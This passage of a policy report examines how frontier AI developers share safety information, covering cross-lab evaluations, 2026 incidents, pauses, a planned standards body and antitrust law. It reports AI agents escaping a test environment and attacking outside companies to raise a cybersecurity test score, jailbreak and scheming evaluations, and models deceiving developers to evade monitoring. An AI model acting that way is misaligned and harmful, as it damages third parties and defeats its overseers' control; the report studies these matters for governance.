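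The agreement also restricts how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief, lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards, designing safety tests and fixing weaknesses in a company's own systems. Such a rule might stop a company from using a shared collection of jailbreaks for ordinary product development. It would be much harder to apply to a warning that a training method had failed, because the recipient could not forget the warning when planning its next training run.

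The Frontier Model Forum says its members have used the channel. Its *Progress Update* from February 2026 mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either harmless or dangerous work. In the May brief, it credited sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies but did not describe the improvements.

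Outsiders cannot check these accounts. The Forum's two updates include neither the number of reports nor the name of any contributor, whereas NASA counts the aviation reports it receives and publishes many of them. In November 2025, before either update came out, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, found that the details of how the agreement was used were unclear.

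The Forum reports that members have shared all three kinds of information the agreement covers, but its examples are mostly about attacks on models and defences against those attacks. None of the examples is a test result that would show how advanced a member's unreleased model was, although the Forum might omit such results from a public update because they are sensitive.

The best-documented use of the channel protects the members' business as well as the public. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a stronger model's answers without permission. Meserole argues that this is also a safety problem, because the copy can acquire the original's abilities without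 its safeguards. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have reason to cooperate on this even if they cared only about profit. The competitor that loses is outside the group, and OpenAI learns little about Anthropic's lead from a report that somebody is copying Claude. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they would tell each other about a failed safety test.

### Testing each other's models

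In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so the tests could run.

| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| **Following the developer's instructions when a user tries to override them** | Slightly better than OpenAI's o3, and better than its other models by more |
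| **Resisting jailbreaks** | Worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini |
| **Not making up facts** | Refused to answer up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more |
| **Not scheming, for example by deceiving users** | Sonnet 4 did best, along with o3; Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering |

According to VentureBeat, both companies found that models which reason before answering resisted jailbreaks, while ordinary chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. Anthropic also found that OpenAI's models could do better at refusing to help with misuse. OpenAI wrote that these findings mostly matched what it was already working on. It had released a new model, GPT-5, earlier in August, before publishing the results. The exercise seems to have confirmed OpenAI's priorities more than it changed them, though OpenAI valued some of Anthropic's less conventional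 scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing.

A developer can also learn about its tests by running them on someone else's models. For one test, OpenAI's staff had developed a series of manipulative conversations by attacking OpenAI's own models, and they replayed them to Claude. OpenAI therefore expected Claude to do better than o3, and it did. In one of the jailbreak tests, Claude seemed to do worse than o3 until OpenAI accounted for mistakes by the software that graded the answers.

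The exercise required less disclosure from the companies than pooling private signals would. Both tested models that were already on sale, so neither revealed what its unreleased models could do. The companies do not seem to have published a second round.

Even access to a public model can cause disputes between rivals. On August 1, 2025, less than four weeks before OpenAI published its results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to test GPT-5, which Anthropic considered a breach of its terms. OpenAI had reportedly compared the two companies' models on programming and creative writing as well as on harmful requests. According to The Decoder, Anthropic promised to keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety tests but did not make clear whether OpenAI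 would qualify. Safety testing is hard to separate from competitive research, because a company that tests a rival's model for safety can also learn which of its abilities to match.

### Safety research that stays inside

Developers publish a good deal of safety research, which rivals can use, but they keep some to themselves. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on an online forum, collects accounts from current and former employees. Calvin French-Owen wrote in 2025 that most of OpenAI's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, thought that most of its research on existential risk was published. Both could be right, since French-Owen also wrote that OpenAI put more effort into practical problems, such as hate speech and AI help with making biological weapons, than into theoretical ones.

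The post also cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. An Anthropic researcher told the post's author that staff were generally very free to publish, but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

Companies may have commercial reasons for holding back safety methods. A developer might want to be the only one with a safe product, or the first to comply if the law becomes stricter. It might also hide a method that works but is too expensive to use, so that nobody can criticise it for not using it. In a 2025 study, employees of self-driving car companies said they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. But there are also more ordinary reasons not to publish. Writing papers takes time, and some safety results would help attackers or make a rival's models more capable.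 The post's author is confident that AI companies hold back some safety research but much less sure why, and thinks the ordinary reasons probably explain most of it.

Rivals may still hear about a company's unpublished research. One former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally, and the Forum's members have exchanged improved safety protocols, among other things. The accounts also predate the accidents of 2026, which may have made companies more open.

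### Accidents that became public

In the summer of 2026, developers began to disclose that models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. The first was OpenAI, whose AI agents escaped from a closed test environment and attacked outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic followed with four incidents, which it reviewed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). CNN then reported a similar case at Meta, and The Indian Express reported one at Google.

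| Company | When the incidents became public (2026) | What its models entered |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | July 21 | At least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs |
| **Anthropic** | July 30 to September 9 | Outside systems, in four incidents |
| **Meta** | August | Another company |
| **Google** | September | Three companies |

OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted the others. A developer that read about it could search the records of its own tests for something similar. Staying silent also became riskier, because customers might suspect a company that reported nothing while its competitors reported break-ins.

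But the sequence could have other causes. Several developers were testing models of similar ability in similar ways, so they may have had similar accidents at about the same time. Reporters, or the companies whose systems the models entered, might have forced the developers to disclose the accidents. The accidents also differed. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, whereas Anthropic had connected its models to the internet by mistake, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Settling the question would require knowing when each company discovered its incidents and when it decided to publish them. Krieger could compare thousands of drug projects, but here there are only four companies to compare.

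No common rule required these announcements. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents but was working on one, and that other companies lacked one too. The Frontier Model Forum's channel does not supply such a requirement, since the Forum has no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to slides it presented at a government workshop in May 2026.

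The explanation of what went wrong is probably the most useful part of an incident disclosure for a rival. OpenAI admitted in a report published on August 26 that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A developer with a similar monitoring system could check whether it would have reacted faster.

The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they called for "collective action". Many of the signatories may have relied on the same few developers' tests, so the number of signatures does not show how much independent evidence there was.

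### Pauses that rivals read about

Rivals learned from OpenAI's public announcement of its two-week pause in August 2026 that the company took the danger seriously enough to stop some of its training. They had no obvious way to check how much it had stopped, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI had told them anything in private.

No rival appears to have announced a pause in response. The day after the announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both delaying some releases or giving selected partners access first. It added that only OpenAI had paused any work and that "neither is stopping". On September 1, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra widely but would at first limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's caution with Anthropic's pursuit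 of new business. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and so had reason to impress investors.

OpenAI later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down.

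These pauses are a poor test of whether one company's restraint spreads to others. They were short and covered only part of OpenAI's work, and rivals may have thought the problem lay in OpenAI's own security. A rival could also have delayed a training run without saying so. But according to Axios, the more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies who signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, thought "intense competitive pressure" prevented any developer from slowing down alone. The petition asked the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development.

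### Plans for a common standards body

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he saw no need for an antitrust waiver. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the talks began before Dario Amodei published his September 12 essay in favour of restraining the most advanced systems. Lehane gave no details of what the companies had told each other about their models.

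The talks concerned Demis Hassabis's proposal for an industry body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, as Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) explains. The three companies first wanted the federal government to oversee the body, but that plan stalled because a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration. By late September they intended to go ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

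Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies had not yet announced how it would enforce the standards, but they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

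A standard for reporting incidents could make developers' reports easier to compare, but it would help rivals only if they saw the reports or received warnings based on them. The published outline of the plan does not specify who would receive them. The authority could copy INPO's approach to nuclear plants and pass on warnings without disclosing a developer's detailed results.

Under the safety audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the auditor would receive a developer's information. A rival would learn about a danger only if the auditor or the developer warned it.

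### Two private discoveries about cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. This is the closest real case so far to the example of two developers that each hold a private signal about a common danger.

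Both companies reported the weaknesses promptly, first to the US government, and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. The public first heard on December 2, when three federal bodies announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, described "a significant threat" in a separate notice, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending*. The companies then confirmed that the discoveries were theirs and said the discoveries posed no immediate threat to the public.

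The companies have not disclosed their methods, the names of the affected algorithms, the exact dates of discovery, or when and how much they told each other. Both are moving their own systems to newer standards without these weaknesses. They had planned to take several more years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. It is impossible to tell from this whether either changed its plans because of what it learned from the other, since its own discovery would have been reason enough to hurry.

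In principle, Anthropic and OpenAI could each have learned from the other how easy the weaknesses were to find. Suppose any laboratory with such models has a 50 percent chance of finding a weakness within a year if it is easy to find, and a 5 percent chance if it is hard. Suppose also that Anthropic, before finding the weakness, thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is easy. Its own discovery raises that figure to 53 percent. Learning that OpenAI independently found the same weakness raises it to 92 percent, and raises Anthropic's estimate of the chance that a third laboratory will find it within a year from 29 to 46 percent. This reasoning applies only if both companies found the same weakness, and they have not made clear whether they did. They did give a similar reason for urgency, pointing out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

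Cooperation was easier in this case than it would be for most warnings about AI. The weaknesses are in mathematics that everyone uses, so neither company had to admit a fault in its own product. A remedy already existed, and a company can adopt it without falling behind in AI. Government agencies responsible for cryptography could warn others and tell them what to do. If a developer instead found that a training method produced deceptive models, the remedy might be to stop using the method, and the developer could fall months behind a rival that kept using it.

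The announcement did reveal that both companies had unreleased models able to help find such weaknesses. But they revealed this together and, intentionally or not, avoided showing which of them was first by withholding the dates of discovery.

The companies also had good reason to keep the methods secret, because attackers could use them. Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks in detail. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other was on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. In December, both companies restricted access to their findings, tightened security around their most capable models and began adding safeguards against new attacks on cryptography. They did not announce any slowdown in developing the models.

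## Competition law and the design of an exchange

Developers that warn one another about a danger may all respond in the same way, such as by postponing a release. The warning can be intended to produce that response, but antitrust enforcers look for matching behaviour when they suspect collusion.

Suppose A and B each plan to release a better model in March, because each fears losing customers to the other. If each learns that the other cannot be ready before June, both can wait without that fear. They gain three months for testing, but their customers wait three months longer for a better model, and neither company has to cut the price of its old one. Two companies that cared nothing for safety would also have reason to exchange release dates, because doing so would help them avoid price cuts.

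The main US rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. The lawyer Nicholas Felstead explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts usually apply one of two standards. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are normally illegal per se, which means that courts do not consider justifications for them. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so two developers that read the same accident report and each decide alone to pause do not violate it, even if their decisions are identical.

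### A vulnerability, a release date and a pause

Telling a rival about a known vulnerability carries the least legal risk. Felstead thinks that sharing incident reports and testing each other's models are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that most such projects would probably survive the rule of reason. Company lawyers are still cautious. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, who testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Identifying a customer who is copying models requires only information, but a joint decision to cut that customer off could look like a boycott.

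A planned release date is more sensitive. Felstead groups release dates with pricing plans as information that could help rivals coordinate without a formal agreement. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to the exchange itself, but it could also treat the exchange as evidence of a secret agreement to delay releases. Access to a rival's unreleased model creates a similar problem if the tester can work out when the model will be ready. A developer can usually leave the date out of a warning about danger. But in Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms often need to see each other's progress to keep to a safe pace, so some of the information that best supports restraint is also legally risky.

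An agreement to pause carries the most risk. Felstead considers four versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers stop work on a type of model after one fails a test for dangerous abilities.

| How the pause comes about | Likely treatment under US law |
|---|---|
| **Each developer decides alone, perhaps under public pressure** | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
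| **Developers sign a contract to pause together** | Considerable risk of being illegal per se, as a restriction of output |
| **Each developer hires the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports that anyone's model has failed** | Still risky, but an independent auditor and objective tests strengthen the case for the rule of reason |
| **A law requires the pause** | No violation |

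A promise that one company makes on its own can become an agreement with another. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but it would presumably need the other company's consent to assist.

An agreement to pause may be unlawful even under the rule of reason, because only benefits to competition count in its favour. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous.

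European law has a similar prohibition. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so companies can break it by exchanging plans without signing a contract. The article allows agreements that promote technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the restrictions are necessary. A 2023 regulation exempts some joint research in advance. Technical cooperation can still be illegal. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

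### Ways to reduce the legal risk

Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) proposes several remedies. The quickest is guidance from the two federal enforcers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They published general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. These presumed that a research collaboration was lawful if at least three independent efforts could substitute for it. That test would help little in an industry with so few leading developers, so Felstead suggests a safe harbour specifically for AI safety research. However, guidance would not prevent states or private companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

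Developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. The department can reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A reply that it does not intend to sue describes only its present intention. Just Security also points out that a reply often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent warning.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees the rule of reason for many joint research projects and standards bodies. Companies that notify the government of a project can also limit any damages they owe to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. The act would probably cover joint work on safety tests, and perhaps the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. But it protects only research ventures based on a contract, so it would not cover a researcher who calls a counterpart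 at another company. It also excludes restrictions on output. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

The most complete remedy is an antitrust exemption like the one Congress gave to cybersecurity in 2015. On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It would let companies exchange information in good faith about six kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons, theft by hostile states, and AI that evades human oversight. It would also let them agree to delay training or release, provided they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction.

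The bill would treat the three exchanges differently. A warning about a vulnerability would qualify if it concerned one of the six risks. A release date would qualify only if companies shared it to reduce such a risk and no substantial part of the exchange served another purpose. A pause would qualify once the companies gave notice, and they would not have to wait for approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove their good faith and their purpose. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop a good-faith agreement, but it would have to show that the agreement was likely to increase the risks overall, for example by letting a less careful rival take the lead.

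Congress does not appear to have passed an exemption. AIP's tracker of science bills lists no action on the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) after its introduction. In June, Representative Bob Latta had proposed a similar exemption, also with notice to the FTC, in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Senators also secured a narrow exemption in a draft of the annual defence bill, as Gold reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). The Justice Department and the FTC asked for public comments on new collaboration guidelines, and several research groups urged them to address AI. Just Security reported that summer, however, that the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security risks.

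### The case against an exemption

In September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked for antitrust permission to coordinate a slower pace of development, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of such requests from companies that also lobby for regulation. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion. Ferguson had opposed the withdrawal of the old guidelines on collaboration, so he is not against all such guidance. The Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse".

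Critics fear that safety agreements among leading developers could shut out smaller competitors. Suppose the leaders agree that every new model needs $20 million of safety tests. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford this, but the expense could keep a start-up out of the market. A joint pause could also protect the leaders if it stopped smaller rivals from catching up while the leaders kept selling their existing models.

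These objections apply more to pauses and shared standards than to warnings. A warning about a vulnerability does not raise prices or shut competitors out of the market, although a company outside the group may suffer if only members hear it. The Senate bill would also protect start-ups that exchanged warnings, even though they do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

Most of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another said antitrust agencies should not be asked to weigh safety against competition because they have no expertise in safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

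It is hard to tell how much sharing the law prevents. Just Security calls antitrust fears a central obstacle, partly because employees of AI companies often say so in private meetings. But the people who wrote the article had advised the bill's sponsors, and a company that does not want to help its rivals has reason to blame the law. In cybersecurity, many companies still shared little after Congress removed the legal risk.

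### Four ways to organise an exchange

A legal exchange can still fail if it reveals too much about the sender or if nobody can check what the sender says. Four designs handle these problems differently.

| Design | What rivals learn about the danger | What rivals learn about the sender's position | Who can check the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct exchange between companies** | Full details, quickly | Often a lot, including how capable its model is | The recipient, if it can repeat the test |
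| **Neutral body that returns only a combined estimate** | How likely the danger is, but not why | Little, if enough developers contribute | The body, if it can see the test records |
| **Report to a government** | Nothing, unless the government warns them | Little, if the warning hides the source | The government, if it can demand records |
| **Publication** | Whatever the sender publishes | The same as everyone else learns | Anyone with the skill and a suitable model |

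Direct exchange between developers works best when speed and detail matter, such as when someone finds a new way around a safeguard that several models share. It works less well for test results, because a rival can learn from them how far ahead the sender is, and because private conversations between competitors are the hardest kind to defend in court.

A neutral body can pool evidence without revealing each developer's results, but only if it has enough members. In the earlier example, the initial chance of danger was 30 percent and each test was right 80 percent of the time. If only A and B contribute and A's result is "safe", A can infer from a combined estimate of 30 percent that B's result was "danger". With five developers and the same result from A, A can infer from an estimate of 10 percent that two of the other four found danger, but not which two.

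The body also has to guard against false reports. If one of the three developers with a "safe" result claimed to have found danger, the combined estimate would rise from 10 to 63 percent. The body would need to see the original records, and preferably to know in advance which tests each developer planned to run. For legal reasons, it should probably report the estimate and let each developer decide what to do. If the developers promised to stop whenever the body told them to, the arrangement would resemble the shared auditor in Felstead's third version of a pause.

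Requiring developers to report to a government addresses the free-riding that weakens voluntary exchanges. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm.

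These duties cover incidents more than warnings from tests. California's definition includes a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but not if this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. A developer whose tests showed that a training method taught models to hide their activity might therefore have nothing to report. Incident reports do not go directly to rivals under either law, so rivals benefit only if officials pass on what they learn.

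A federal bill under discussion in June 2026 would go further. Government-licensed auditors would look for safety incidents, and developers would have to report any hazards the auditors found or pay $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. NetChoice, an industry group, objected that the audits could expose trade secrets.

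Published risk information reaches developers that don't belong to an exchange, including foreign ones, and lets outside researchers look for mistakes. Customers can see it too, so it is harder to use for secret collusion. But attackers can also read about a vulnerability before anyone has fixed it.

### Different details for different recipients

An exchange can combine these designs by giving each recipient only the details it needs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports support for such tiered access at a workshop of 22 experts on models of how AI might cause harm. The experts favoured sharing general findings widely but giving detailed scenarios and numbers only to trusted technical bodies. How much a recipient could see might depend on its security clearance or legal duties.

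Every developer might receive a description of the training method that teaches models to hide their activity, with a warning to check for the problem. A neutral evaluator could see the test records and confirm the result. A government might also learn which company had found the problem and whether anyone was still using the method. Rivals would not need the sender's name, test scores or release date, though with so few developers they might guess who the sender was.

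Tiered access depends on an organisation that developers trust. Workshop participants wanted one independent of both government and industry, and cited NASA's aviation reporting system as a model. They also thought an organisation should not audit a developer that it sells other services to.

The participants also raised liability. A developer that discloses a danger before it has a remedy may give evidence to people who want to sue it, or to a regulator. Developers have some reason to worry about regulators. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026, one day after technology leaders signed the White House accord, the FTC decided to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over possible harm to consumers.

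Some participants therefore suggested a safe harbour for developers that disclose dangers early. The Senate bill would not provide one, because its exemption covers only antitrust law. A broader safe harbour could stop courts and regulators from using a developer's warning as evidence against it, while leaving the developer liable for any harm proved by other evidence. If the safe harbour removed that liability too, a careless company could escape responsibility for an accident by reporting it first.
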